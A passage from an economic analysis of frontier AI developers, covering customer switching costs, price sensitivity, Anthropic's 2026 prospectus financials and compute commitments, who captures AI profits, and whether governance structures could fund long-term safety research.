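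Data from Vercel, a company that routes requests to many developers' models, fit this account. Woolf reports that by October 2026 the average cost per token had fallen to 43 per cent of its April level. Total spending still increased, so usage must have grown more than 2.3-fold. He attributes this to models improving faster than they became cheaper. If so, some customers would have spent more even without the price cuts. Vercel may also have gained customers who previously bought elsewhere.

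Usage can grow faster than the 24 per cent a month in the worked example. Epoch AI found that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at list prices, was recently doubling about every month. But because these researchers are OpenAI's own employees, their use is an expense for the company rather than a source of revenue.

Higher customer spending also doesn't guarantee a larger surplus for the developers. Suppose a developer sells 100 million units at $10 each and spends $4 to serve each one. Its revenue is $1 billion, which leaves a surplus of $600 million to pay for training. If the price halves and usage triples, revenue rises to $1.5 billion but the surplus falls to $300 million. If the cost of serving each unit also halves, the surplus rises to $900 million. The benefit of growing demand may therefore go to the developers, their customers, or the companies that supply the chips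 and data centres.

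## What keeps customers from leaving

A developer that has lost its capability lead, and whose rivals charge less, can still earn a good margin if its customers stay. They may stay because of switching costs, which are the money or effort it takes to move to another supplier. A developer can charge up to that amount more than an equally good rival before its customers would gain by moving.

Suppose a company spends $200,000 a year on a model, and moving to an equally good one would take $50,000 of its engineers' time. A rival that charges 20 per cent less would save the company $40,000 a year, so the move would pay for itself after 15 months. By then the best model will probably have changed several times, so the company may prefer to wait for its current supplier to cut prices. If the company spent $2 million a year and the engineering work cost the same, it would recover that cost in less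 than seven weeks. Rising AI spending therefore makes switching more attractive, although a company that uses a model ten times as much has often built more around it, which makes switching more expensive.

Switching costs do not guarantee large profits either. Developers that expect customers to stay for years have reason to attract them with low prices or free use, which offsets part of the profit they earn later.

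### What might hold them

Customers may stay with a developer because they trust a familiar name. Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025), in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, studied model use on OpenRouter and on Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. They found that open-weight models cost about 87 per cent less than closed ones with similar benchmark scores, yet closed models still accounted for most use in 2025. They suggest that benchmarks may miss real differences in quality, or that customers may care about reputation, privacy and support. If quality explains this, customers will have less reason to stay once a rival's model is as good.

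Stored information may also keep customers from leaving. A chatbot that remembers a user's job and past projects can give more useful answers than one that doesn't, though the user can copy some of this information to a new chatbot as text. Businesses have a similar problem with the long histories that coding agents resend at each step. *Measuring and Charging for Retained Context in Long-Context LLM Services* (2026) tested the cost of moving such a history by sending the same text to a DeepSeek model that had it cached and a Qwen model that did not. For a history of 100,000 tokens, Qwen's full input price was about 20 times DeepSeek's price for cached text, and Qwen also split the text into 1.38 times as many tokens.

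But when DeepSeek also had to process the history from the beginning, Qwen cost 44 to 47 per cent less. The extra cost of moving came from losing the cache, and a customer can avoid it by switching providers between tasks. The extra cost is also small for a single conversation. At the list price of GPT-6.1 Sol, a new customer would pay 20 cents to send 100,000 tokens for the first time, compared with one cent to read them from the cache.

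Companies also write instructions for a particular model, connect it to their data and test the results, and they may have to repeat some of this work if they switch. ITPro's *What enterprises can learn from Anthropic's IPO prospectus about vendor dependency* (2026) cites a Zapier survey of 500 American executives, which found that 47 per cent of companies would stop functioning properly if their main AI supplier cut them off the next day. A planned move to another supplier would do less damage than a sudden cutoff.

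In the summer of 2026, Anthropic switched off its top models for everyone in response to an order to keep foreign nationals off them. Jan Karstens, chief technology officer of the software company Avantra, told ITPro that teams that had planned for losing any supplier barely noticed, while everyone else had to scramble.

Long contracts could hold customers more firmly, but about 80 per cent of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 came from customers who paid according to use. The Indian Express (2026) takes this figure from the prospectus Anthropic published in October, before its planned share sale. Some large customers had promised to spend a minimum amount over one or more years. The journalists Muppidi and Hirsch add that many others could reduce or cancel their spending at any time. In *Anthropic's Proposed IPO Will Change The Economics Of Enterprise AI*, the research firm Forrester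 advises companies to resist long contracts.

Cloud companies make it easier to start using a model. A company that already buys computing from Amazon can add Claude without setting up a separate account with Anthropic. According to ITPro, 48 per cent of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026 came through its cloud partners, about the same share as in 2025. But the large cloud companies sell several developers' models, so a customer can switch models without changing cloud provider.

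### Using several suppliers at once

Multi-homing, or using several suppliers at once, makes leaving easier because a customer has already connected and tested an alternative. Companies usually reach a model through an application programming interface (API), which lets their software send it requests. OpenRouter offers hundreds of models through one API and lets customers name a fallback in case their first choice is unavailable. Demirer and colleagues report that it charges 5.5 per cent when customers buy credits. A company can therefore make switching much easier for a small fraction of its spending on models.

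Many companies still relied mainly on one AI model in mid-2025. On Azure, the share of companies using more than one model in a month rose from about 25 per cent in mid-2023 to about 50 per cent two years later. But most of the companies using more than one still gave over 90 per cent of their use to a single model, and Demirer and colleagues concluded that they were mainly experimenting with the others.

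The Azure figures do not show exactly how many developers each company used. Azure didn't yet sell Claude, so a company that used GPT-4o on Azure and Claude on Amazon would have appeared to use only one model. A company that used two OpenAI models would have appeared to multi-home even though it used only one developer. The data also end in June 2025, a year before the price war.

### How much customers respond to price

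Economists measure how customers respond to price with price elasticity, roughly the percentage by which use rises when the price falls by 1 per cent. *State of AI* (2026), a study of 100 trillion tokens on OpenRouter, found that models priced 10 per cent lower had only 0.5 to 0.7 per cent more use, an elasticity of at most 0.07. It concluded that closed models kept their pricing power for important work. But the study compared different models, and better models usually cost more and attract more users, so its estimate can understate how much price matters.

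Demirer and colleagues reduced this problem by comparing companies that host the same open-weight model. They estimated a price elasticity of 0.55 before allowing for differences between models, and 1.11 in their preferred version. At that elasticity, a host that raised its price by 10 per cent would lose about 10 per cent of its use. This is a weak response given that customers could get the same model elsewhere, and OpenRouter's automatic routing may account for some of it. The estimate also doesn't measure how readily customers move from one developer's model to another's.

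A temporary discount in 2026 gives more direct evidence. OpenRouter's *GPT 5.6 Discounts & Jevons Paradox* reports that OpenAI halved the price of two models, GPT-5.6 Terra and Luna, for OpenRouter customers between 27 July and 14 August. OpenAI also cut its list prices on 30 July, which brought the total reduction to 60 per cent for Terra and 90 per cent for Luna. Daily use of Terra rose 5.6-fold and daily use of Luna rose 13.8-fold. Use of GPT-5.6 Sol, which had no discount until 17 August, rose only 11 per cent.

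The two discounted models' share of all tokens on OpenRouter rose from 0.7 to 7.8 per cent. About three quarters of the gain came from other developers' models, and the rest from other OpenAI models. A large enough price cut can draw use away from rivals within weeks.

More than 100,000 customers used Terra or Luna during the discount. In the six days after it ended, 32 per cent of them used one of the models again, and 18 per cent used them at least as much as before. Total use was 38 per cent higher than the average during the discount, so the customers who stayed must have included some very heavy users. However, six days is a short period, and OpenAI's list-price cuts still applied, so customers who stayed with Luna were paying 80 per cent less than its original price.

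### Start-ups and software developers

The best record of customers moving between OpenAI and Anthropic also comes from OpenRouter. Hindustan Times' *The AI Price War Is Heating Up* reports on about 120,000 companies that used both developers' tools. At the beginning of 2026, three quarters of these companies' spending on the two developers went to Anthropic. By September the split was roughly even. Most of the spending came from start-ups built around AI, along with some older technology companies and large enterprises.

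Anthropic's sales to these companies may still have grown. Its share of their spending on the two developers fell from three quarters to half, so its revenue would have risen if that spending grew by more than 50 per cent. OpenAI's share could therefore have risen mainly because customers gave it their new work.

Ramp's data on spending by its 70,000 customers shows an even closer contest. In mid-September they spent more on OpenAI's models than on Anthropic's for the first time since December, but Anthropic was narrowly ahead again by the end of that week. Ramp's sample includes some Fortune 500 companies but overrepresents fast-growing companies that adopt technology quickly, and it excludes individual developers.

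These shifts did not follow changes in which company led Epoch AI's capability index. OpenAI led the index from December 2025 to June 2026, but Ramp's customers spent the most on Anthropic during that time. In April, Anthropic also passed OpenAI in the number of business customers, according to Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026). Anthropic took first place on the index with Fable 5 in June, just before OpenAI began to win customers with cheaper models. A general index may not measure what these customers wanted, especially if they mostly used the models for programming.

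Retool, a software company, shows how easily such customers can move. Its chief executive, David Hsu, said that it switched back and forth between Anthropic and OpenAI at the start of the year and mostly used OpenAI after the release of GPT-5.6. He estimated that he spent about 20 per cent less as a result. Retool also avoided Fable 5 because Anthropic kept users' data for 30 days, while most of Retool's contracts promised customers that it would delete all their data. Anthropic said it kept the data for trust and safety. It lost some business because of this safety measure, and later gave some customers control of the stored data.

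David Zhu, chief executive of another start-up, Reevo, said his company was moving towards OpenAI partly to save money and partly to avoid relying on one developer, but that his preference could change again. Michael Szklarski of the videogame start-up ReadyM still preferred Fable 5.1 because his company often needed the most advanced models, though he also wanted to reduce the cost.

Open-weight and Chinese models have gained more in tokens than in money. The Dong-A Ilbo, a South Korean newspaper, reports that Chinese models received about 48 per cent of requests on OpenRouter between 5 and 11 October. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic together received 40.3 per cent, with OpenAI at 18.6 per cent, Google at 17.8 and Anthropic, by subtraction, at about 3.9.

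Daily spending on Google's models through OpenRouter did not pass spending on Anthropic's until 30 November, according to EconoTimes' *Google Models Take First 2026 Spending Lead Over Anthropic on OpenRouter* (2026). So in early October, customers were spending at least as much on Anthropic's models as on Google's, even though they sent Anthropic's fewer than a quarter as many requests.

Cheap models can attract enormous use. The Hong Kong news service etnet reported in *【ＡＩ】中國AI大模型周調用量環比增近50%，DeepSeek單款模型達100萬億Token創新高* (2026) that a single DeepSeek model processed 100 trillion tokens in the last full week of November. That was about 40 per cent of all tokens on OpenRouter. At DeepSeek's lowest input price of 15 cents per million, 100 trillion input tokens would cost about $15 million. Anthropic could earn the same from less than 4 trillion input tokens at Opus 5.5's price. Both calculations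 ignore cache discounts and the higher price of output.

The pattern is similar on Vercel, whose customers are mostly people building software. Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks* reports that open models processed more than half of Vercel's text traffic in August 2026, up from 13 per cent in April. Anthropic still received nearly two thirds of the spending. Customers seem to have moved simpler work to open models but still pay much more for Claude on other tasks. Anthropic could lose that revenue if a cheap model became good enough to do those tasks.

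Customers can also move back to closed models, or away from an early leader among the open ones. Demirer and colleagues found that open models' share of OpenRouter tokens rose from about 25 per cent in January 2025 to 45 per cent in August, then fell back to 25 per cent by December after xAI released a popular closed coding model. The investor Tunguz (2025) reports that DeepSeek's share among open models fell from nearly 80 to 40 per cent that year. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) finds that by July 2026 the closed models of the four leading American developers had 23 per cent of OpenRouter traffic, although their total use was still growing. It concludes that switching costs may slow the move to cheaper models but will not stop it when the savings are large.

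### Large companies

Developers who use OpenRouter may be unusually quick to switch models. The data company YipitData found that price cuts affected customer groups very differently, with OpenRouter users moving to cheaper models much faster than others. A bank that has to approve a supplier and check how a model handles confidential data will probably take longer to switch than a start-up with ten engineers.

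Anthropic's prospectus seems to show remarkable loyalty. It reported net revenue retention of about 900 per cent as of September 2026. This figure compares what a group of customers spends now with what the same group spent a year earlier:

net revenue retention = current revenue from last year's customers / last year's revenue from those customers

The retention figure includes customers who left, but higher spending by those who stayed can hide the losses. Suppose ten customers each spent $10 last year. Four have left, and each of the remaining six now spends $150. Revenue from the group has risen from $100 to $900, so retention is 900 per cent even though 40 per cent of the customers have gone.

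The figure also does not measure whether customers are giving a larger share of their business to a rival. Suppose a company's spending on Claude rises from $300 to $2,700 while its spending on OpenAI rises from $100 to $2,700. Anthropic's retention is 900 per cent, but its share of the company's spending has fallen from 75 to 50 per cent. The OpenRouter data and Anthropic's retention figure can therefore both be right.

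In a market growing this fast, retention mainly measures how much customers have increased their use of AI. Anthropic's total revenue in the first half of 2026 was about 14 times what it had been a year earlier. PitchBook (2026) had estimated in June that Anthropic's retention was 140 per cent, with an upper limit of 170 per cent. The reported figure is good evidence that customers found Claude useful enough to expand its use, but much weaker evidence that they would stay if a rival offered something equally good for less.

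Much of Anthropic's revenue comes from a small number of accounts. The research firm Sacra reports that more than 11,900 customers each brought in at least $100,000 over the previous 12 months. Together they accounted for $26.1 billion, or 74 per cent of revenue, an average of about $2.2 million each. About 40 million smaller customers brought in the rest, an average of roughly $230 each. More than half of the Fortune 500 were among the larger customers, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus* (2026).

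Five customers provided about a quarter of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026. Their share fell from 36 per cent in the first quarter to 21 per cent in the third, even though each spent a record amount that quarter, because Anthropic's other business was growing faster. Two customers each accounted for 12 per cent of revenue in 2025, but none exceeded 10 per cent in the first nine months of 2026. Losing one of the five would still be serious, since each brought in about 5 per cent of revenue on average.

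Anthropic also has to keep releasing new models to hold these customers. Yeni Şafak reports that more than 80 per cent of the company's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 came from models less than six months old. Demirer and colleagues saw a similar shift to newer models on OpenRouter after the release of Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025. Many customers stayed with Claude but quickly left the older version: use of Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell by almost as much as use of the new model rose, and use of other developers' leading models barely changed.

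Harrison Rolfes, an analyst interviewed in Morningstar's *Anthropic's IPO will be huge—and risky*, said that Anthropic still needed to create switching costs by becoming part of how its customers work. Coding agents and other tools that work inside a company's own systems could do this better than a model that only answers requests. But companies that build those tools to work with several models can change the model and keep the tools.

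### Consumers

ChatGPT reportedly has about 1.2 billion weekly users, and habit may do more to keep them than to keep business customers. Someone who uses a chatbot to plan meals or rewrite emails has little reason to compare models every month. Most of the 2026 price cuts applied to APIs, so they did not affect people who use a free service or pay a fixed subscription.

Consumers can also easily use more than one assistant. A person who opens both ChatGPT and Google's Gemini in the same week counts as a weekly user of each, so ChatGPT could keep all its weekly users even as they ask Gemini more of their questions. Google can also put Gemini in front of people through Android phones, its browser and its office software. Such placement helps Google and Microsoft more than OpenAI, which has to reach most of its users through devices and software that other companies control.

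A large audience is also expensive to serve. If one in twenty of 1.2 billion users paid $20 a month, they would bring in $14.4 billion a year. If each of the others cost $1 a month to serve, they would use up almost $13.7 billion of that, leaving about $700 million to serve the paying users and train models. OpenAI could keep its audience for years and still earn little from it, unless more users paid or the company found another way to make money from free use.

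## What the developers earn and what they have committed

Falling prices and easy switching limit what a developer can earn, but only its accounts can show whether any rent is left. Anthropic has published the fullest accounts of any company that sells only frontier AI. On 26 October 2026 it filed a prospectus, the document an American company must publish before it sells shares to the public, and on 2 November it added results for the third quarter. A prospectus must contain audited annual accounts, but the figures for 2026 are Anthropic's own, and EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026) describes the third-quarter results as unaudited.

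### Revenue and operating results

Anthropic's revenue was $41 million in 2023. The table gives later results in billions of dollars. The operating result is revenue minus the costs of running the business, including research. It excludes interest and changes in the value of financial obligations.

| Period | Revenue | Operating result | Computing cost | Computing as share of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
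| 2024 | 0.39 | −2.98 | – | – |
| 2025 | 4.59 | −8.06 | 7.3 | 159% |
| First quarter 2026 | 4.73 | −1.67 | 3.4 | 72% |
| Second quarter 2026 | 11.56 | 0.97 | 5.6 | 48% |
| Third quarter 2026 | 16.96 | −0.57 | 9.9 | 58% |

Financial Express reports the annual results, and its *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026) gives the second- and third-quarter results. The 2025 computing cost comes from a Wall Street Journal report quoted on the blog thezvi, and the third-quarter cost comes from The Tribune's *Anthropic revenue surges 1,127% to USD 17 billion in Q3* (2026). The second-quarter cost is calculated from Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026), which reports that Anthropic earned $2.08 for each dollar it spent on computing. The first-quarter figures are the half-year totals minus the second-quarter figures.

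In the first half of 2025, Anthropic spent about twice as much on computing as it earned. A year later, computing costs were 55 per cent of revenue, according to The Indian Express's *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026). In the second quarter of 2026, the company made its first operating profit, of $974 million. In the third quarter, revenue rose by 47 per cent, but computing costs rose by nearly 80 per cent, and Anthropic made an operating loss of $567 million.

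Anthropic attributed the loss mainly to $5 billion of computing capacity secured under short-term commitments. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic reports $567 million loss* (2026) explains that the company usually books capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, but customers wanted more than it had booked, and capacity bought at short notice costs significantly more. Anthropic also recorded a $2 billion charge for a programme that matches its employees' donations to charity. It paid no cash for this during the quarter, and without the charge it would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion.

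Anthropic prefers an adjusted figure that leaves out the donation charges and the shares it gives to staff. On that measure its profit rose from $2.2 billion to $2.5 billion, while its margin fell from 19 to 15 per cent. Shares given to staff are a real cost, though, because without them the company would probably have to pay higher salaries.

Revenue growth slowed sharply, from about 144 per cent in the second quarter to 47 per cent. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong* (2026) raises the possibility that demand for Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, is nearing saturation. Anthropic's statement that customers wanted more computing than it could supply suggests otherwise, and thezvi attributes some of the slowdown to stronger models from OpenAI.

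Price cuts had little effect on these results. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reports that lower prices on new models and contractual discounts reduced revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters, less than 4 per cent of third-quarter revenue. But Anthropic made its largest cuts in September, so the third quarter includes only a few weeks of the lower prices. The fourth-quarter results will better show the price war's effect.

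Comparing revenue across developers also requires care. Anthropic counts everything customers pay through cloud marketplaces as revenue, even though the cloud company keeps part of it (Collins, 2026, *Anthropic, First Read*). A rival that counted only its own share would report less revenue for the same sales.

### Why the net loss is so much larger

Anthropic's net loss for the first nine months of 2026 was about $104 billion, more than three times its revenue. About nine tenths of this, $94.3 billion, was an accounting charge on convertible notes and similar instruments. A convertible note is a loan that the lender can exchange for shares. Suppose an investor lends a company $1 billion and may take a fixed number of shares instead of repayment. If the value of those shares rises to $3 billion, so does the company's obligation, and accounting rules make it record the extra $2 billion as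 a loss even though it has paid no cash. The other shareholders bear the loss, because they will own a smaller part of a more valuable company.

Anthropic's reported net loss grew as its prospects looked better to investors, so the loss is a poor guide to whether the company can pay for research, and its cash is a better one. By the end of June, Anthropic had raised $141.1 billion from investors and still held $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments. thezvi also reports a positive cash flow of $3.9 billion in the first half of the year. *Seven numbers that explain Anthropic’s business after IPO announcement* (Muppidi and Hirsch, 2026) reports that the cash earned more than $1 billion in interest over the same six months.

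### Profitable models and an unprofitable company

Anthropic earns far more from its models than it spends running them. Tom's Hardware calculates that serving customers cost $2.4 billion in the first half of 2026, which left 85 cents of every dollar of revenue. After fees to cloud partners and marketing costs, 66 cents remained, compared with 2 cents a year earlier. On revenue of $16.3 billion, that left about $10.8 billion, more than Anthropic spent on computing for all purposes in 2025. It has therefore probably recovered the computing costs of the models it trained that year.

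This surplus is quasi-rent. Tom's Hardware estimates that Anthropic spent at least $5.9 billion over the same six months on computing for training, research and its own use of Claude. After salaries and other costs, the company made an operating loss of $693 million.

American accounting rules generally treat research as an expense when it happens, so the cost of training the next model reduces the profit from the current one. Let C be the cost of training the current model. If the model earns m times that cost over the following year, and the next model costs g times as much to train, the company's result for the year is:

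result = (m − g) × C

Suppose every model earns twice its training cost, and training costs grow 2.4-fold a year, Epoch AI's estimate of the long-run trend. The table shows the results, in billions of dollars, for a company that spends $1 billion training its first model and stops after its third.

| Year | Earned by the current model | Spent on the next model | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1.00 | −1.00 |
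| 2 | 2.00 | 2.40 | −0.40 |
| 3 | 4.80 | 5.76 | −0.96 |
| 4 | 11.52 | 0 | 11.52 |

Each model earns twice its training cost, yet the company loses money every year until it stops training new ones. Its total profit of $9.2 billion depends almost entirely on the last model, which cost more than the first two combined. If the last model earned only half its training cost, the total would shrink to about $0.5 billion. A developer in this position can't tell from its past successes whether it will ever earn an economic rent.

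Halting new training runs may not work either. Garicano and Saa-Requejo argue that developers have to put every dollar into the next training run because rivals catch up as soon as a leader slows down. The example assumes that the last model sells as well as the earlier ones for a full year, even as rivals release several better models.

The share of revenue that comes from new models suggests how often Anthropic has to repeat the investment. The newspaper Yeni Şafak reports that Anthropic told investors that models less than six months old bring in more than 80 per cent of its revenue. If that is right, these models brought in at least $13.6 billion in the third quarter, and all older models at most $3.4 billion. The percentage is less certain than the revenue figure because it is reported secondhand.

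Anthropic would not necessarily lose four fifths of its sales by skipping a release, because many customers who move to a new Claude model would otherwise have kept using the old one. But rivals also release new models within months, so Anthropic probably has about half a year to earn most of what a model will bring in. Some of its releases may also be cheaper updates of existing models that did not need a full training run.

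### The commitments

Anthropic has committed to spend far more than it has earned. Its purchase and lease commitments total $895.4 billion, nearly all of it for computing and infrastructure. About $69.8 billion falls due in the twelve months after September 2026 and about $447.5 billion by the end of 2030, with most of the rest due between 2031 and 2045. The next table lists the largest contracts named in the prospectus. The amounts and terms come from Tom's Hardware, except for Google's amount, which is the higher figure that Hindustan Times reports from the amended filing.

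| Supplier | Amount ($ billion) | Runs to | Can Anthropic cancel? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broadcom | 161.2 | Five-year leases | No, except on default |
| Google | about 121 | 2033 | No, unless Google breaks the contract |
| SpaceX's AI unit | up to 120.5 | 2029 | Yes, on 90 days' notice from early 2027 |
| Amazon | at least 110 | 2036 | No, unless Amazon breaks the contract |
| Microsoft | at least 44.9 | 2033 | Only for breach or capacity not delivered |
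| Nscale | up to 44.6 | 2033 | Only for breach, or missed delivery or availability targets |
| Lambda | about 41.3 | 2034 | $34.9 billion of it, if Lambda fails to secure a site in time |

In all, $213.8 billion of the commitments carry termination rights or begin only if certain conditions are met. The remaining commitments, about $680 billion, have no such rights or conditions. Anthropic owes the minimum payments to Google and Amazon even if it leaves the capacity idle. The SpaceX contract is the most flexible, but SpaceX, which owns Anthropic's competitor xAI, can also cancel it. At full delivery, the contract will supply about $3.1 billion of computing a month, which would be hard to replace within 90 days.

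Published totals for Anthropic's commitments range from $265.6 billion to $895.4 billion, partly because they count different things. The lowest, in IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals $80.7B Net Loss* (2026), covers fixed or guaranteed minimum payments under contracts in force at the end of June and excludes equipment leases such as Broadcom's. Hindustan Times gives $314 billion for purchase commitments in the amended filing. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* (2026) cites a Reuters figure of at least $518 billion from an earlier confidential draft, about 80 per cent of which is non-cancellable or payable regardless of use.

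The larger totals are easier to reconcile. Kahawatungu's *Anthropic S-1 IPO Filing* (2026) adds up the seven contracts above, with Google's at its original amount, and gets $637 billion. The New York Times total of $807 billion, reported by Muppidi and Hirsch, adds $150 billion for further Google chips and $20 billion for AMD chips. Anthropic leaves these last two deals out of its own total of $895.4 billion because they have no fixed price, so that total must include roughly $250 billion of other arrangements. EconoTimes notes that Anthropic's total covers leases not yet started and deals signed after September. Adding every arrangement without a fixed price would bring it to more than $1 trillion.

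Anthropic had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September. According to the news site The Tech Portal, it then sold about 980 million shares to the public in November for $81.3 billion. Chip and cloud companies bought another $26 billion of shares privately. Existing shareholders could also sell some of their shares in the public offering, and according to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the company receives nothing from those sales. Anthropic therefore had at most about $239 billion after the offering.

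That sum would cover the next year's commitments more than three times over, and a little over half of those due by the end of 2030. Anthropic could therefore survive a bad year or two, but it needs revenue to keep growing quickly to meet its longer-term commitments. The payments due by the end of 2030 average about $105 billion a year, compared with annualized third-quarter revenue of $68 billion. If computing continued to take 58 per cent of revenue, Anthropic would need revenue of about $180 billion a year to make those payments. Understanding AI similarly concludes that annual revenue must reach hundreds of billions of dollars.

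Anthropic's customers have committed to spend much less than Anthropic has. At the end of June, Anthropic had about $10.8 billion of contracted revenue still to come, less than two months of sales at the third quarter's rate (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*). It has been offering discounts to customers who commit to minimum spending over several years.

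Fixed commitments can turn a fall in revenue into a loss. Suppose a company earns $100 billion, owes $60 billion for computing and spends $30 billion on everything else, leaving a profit of $10 billion. If rivals' prices then force its revenue down by 20 per cent, it still owes the $60 billion and loses $10 billion unless it cuts other spending. Long-horizon safety research would be part of that other spending, and it is much easier to cut than a computing contract with Amazon.

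Anthropic had reasons to accept this risk. Long contracts are cheaper than the short-term capacity that led to its third-quarter loss, and it expects to save more with dedicated infrastructure, including its own data centres, which Forlini (2026) describes in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*. Lenders still see some danger. According to thezvi, Anthropic's bonds are rated BB+, one step below investment grade.

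### Other developers' money

OpenAI has not published comparable accounts. It filed confidentially for a share sale, but its chief executive, Sam Altman, then said the sale would not take place in 2026. In late September Axios reported, citing unnamed sources, that OpenAI's annual recurring revenue was close to $70 billion. That is about the same as Anthropic's annualized third-quarter revenue, though the two measures may not count the same things. Bloomberg reported at about the same time that OpenAI was seeking at least $30 billion from investors. A year earlier, The Information had reported that OpenAI expected to use up about $115 billion of cash by the end of 2029. That forecast predates most of OpenAI's recent growth, but a company seeking this much new money is probably not yet funding its expansion from profit.

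Alphabet and Meta, by contrast, reported net profits of about $132 billion and $60 billion in their audited accounts for 2025, mostly from businesses built on advertising. Alphabet does not publish separate profits for Google's Gemini models, so outsiders cannot tell whether the models earn more than they cost. This may not matter much for a slow research project, since Alphabet could pay for it even if Gemini lost money for years.

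The spending race puts pressure on these companies too. Khaleej Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing shows explosive growth, risks and staggering costs* (2026) reports that Meta aimed to raise up to $95 billion by selling shares, one and a half times its 2025 profit. A company with a secure surplus would not usually need to raise money this way. Meta's advertising profits protect its research only to the extent that they exceed what it chooses to spend on chips.

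xAI depends on SpaceX, which makes its own money from rocket launches and satellite internet. SpaceX raised $85.7 billion from its share sale in June 2026, and Khaleej Times reports that it also agreed a $40 billion deal with the investment firm Apollo to lease AI chips and servers. Its contract with Anthropic could bring in about $37 billion a year at the full monthly rate. SpaceX can therefore earn a large income from frontier AI even if xAI's own models fall further behind, as long as some other developer wants the chips.

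High-Flyer, the hedge fund that backs DeepSeek, earns its money by trading. Neither company publishes full accounts, so the size of High-Flyer's subsidy to DeepSeek is unknown. The trading profits don't depend on whether DeepSeek's models sell, which protects DeepSeek's research from a price war in AI but exposes it to a bad year in the markets.

### Who collects the rents

Garicano and Saa-Requejo argued in May 2026 that most of the profit from AI would go to companies other than the model developers. In their account, developers sit between customers who can switch immediately and suppliers with few rivals, such as TSMC, Nvidia and the memory makers SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron. Open-weight models also limit what developers can charge. MiniMax M2.5 cost $1.15 per million output tokens at the time, against $25 for Claude Opus 4.6. They expected gains for companies that reorganise their work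 around AI, because in most jobs a slightly better model matters less than a well-designed way of using it.

In the financial year that ended in January 2026, Nvidia made a net profit of about $120 billion on revenue of about $216 billion. It kept more than half of its revenue after research and all other costs, and few companies of any size have earned so much above cost. Anthropic, by contrast, made an operating loss of about $1.3 billion over the first nine months of 2026.

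Anthropic's results have still been better than this account suggests. Garicano and Saa-Requejo noted that the company expected an operating profit of about $559 million for the second quarter, and it made $974 million. They were also right to pass on a warning that losses might return later in the year. Anthropic keeps 66 cents of each dollar of revenue after serving costs, partner fees and marketing, so it has some power over its prices, at least while capacity is scarce and customers will pay more for Claude. It spends most of that money trying to keep this advantage.

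Long contracts can also shift profit from suppliers to developers. Suppose Anthropic has agreed to pay $2 an hour for a chip and the going rate rises to $5. Anthropic can use the chip for work worth $5 an hour, and the supplier forgoes the $3 difference. If the going rate falls to $1, Anthropic overpays by $1 an hour until the contract ends. Anthropic has committed to hundreds of billions of dollars of capacity, so its future profits depend heavily on whether computing stays scarce.

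Some of Anthropic's suppliers are also shareholders. AMD, Broadcom, Alphabet, Microsoft, Nvidia and TSMC bought the $26 billion of shares that Anthropic sold privately in November, and Amazon and Google each own a stake worth more than $100 billion at the offer price. If Anthropic earns rents, these companies will receive part of them as shareholders, in addition to what it pays them for computing. Employees also take a portion, because they are paid partly in shares. Anthropic's operating result and adjusted profit differed by about $3 billion in the third quarter. The donation charge accounts for $2 billion of that, and the remaining $1 billion or so is mostly shares for a staff of 5,300.

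### Who may decide to spend on slow work

A developer's surplus will fund slow research only if the people who control the company choose to spend it that way. Ordinary shareholders could object to a ten-year project that yields no product, so it matters whether they can outvote the managers who support it.

Anthropic's seven founders jointly hold a single share that carries 50.1 per cent of the votes on ordinary matters, so other shareholders can't outvote them on those matters. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial interest in the company, elects four of the seven directors. Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, so its directors must weigh shareholders' returns against its stated purpose, the responsible development of AI for humanity's long-term benefit. These rules protect a manager who wants to fund slow safety work, but the voting rights don't oblige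 the founders or the Trust to fund any.

thezvi concludes from the prospectus that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust, and considers the Trust a sound governance body but not one particularly focused on AI safety. If the founders decided that Anthropic had to put everything into its next model to survive, the Trust might not be able to stop them.

Anthropic has another possible source of long-term funding for safety research. According to Kahawatungu, 5 per cent of its shares will go to an Anthropic Public Benefit Fund. If this means 5 per cent of the shares outstanding, the stake was worth about $55 billion at the offer price. Employees have also pledged shares to charity, and the company matches some of these gifts. A fund or charity that sold its shares early could support research for decades, whatever happened to Anthropic afterwards, but one that kept them would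 lose money when the company was in trouble. The fund and the charities could also choose to spend on something other than AI safety.

OpenAI has a similar arrangement. Since it reorganised in October 2025, a non-profit called the OpenAI Foundation has appointed the company's directors. The foundation began with about 26 per cent of the shares, and OpenAI announced that the foundation would commit $25 billion to health and to protecting society against harms from AI. Most of the foundation's wealth is in OpenAI itself, so it could afford less if competition reduced the company's value. But a foundation doesn't need to earn a return on a research grant, and it could pay universities for work that no developer would profit from.

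Founders control Meta and Alphabet. Mark Zuckerberg has about 60 per cent of the votes at Meta, and Larry Page and Sergey Brin together have just over half at Alphabet. Elon Musk has similar power at SpaceX, as does Liang Wenfeng at DeepSeek. These founders can support slow research for as long as they like or end it at any time. Zuckerberg moved away from open models within about two years of arguing for them, which shows how quickly a founder's priorities can change.

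The next table shows how the developers fare under each of the three meanings of secure profit. The leads listed are those on the Epoch Capabilities Index since March 2023.

| Developer | Lasting capability lead | Lasting margin over full cost | Funding that could outlast a lost lead or margin | Basis for the financial entries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | No. Longest lead 86 days | Not yet. One quarter of operating profit, then a loss | Large cash reserve, but much larger commitments. A public benefit fund holding shares | Audited to 2025, company-stated for 2026, press reports for the fund |
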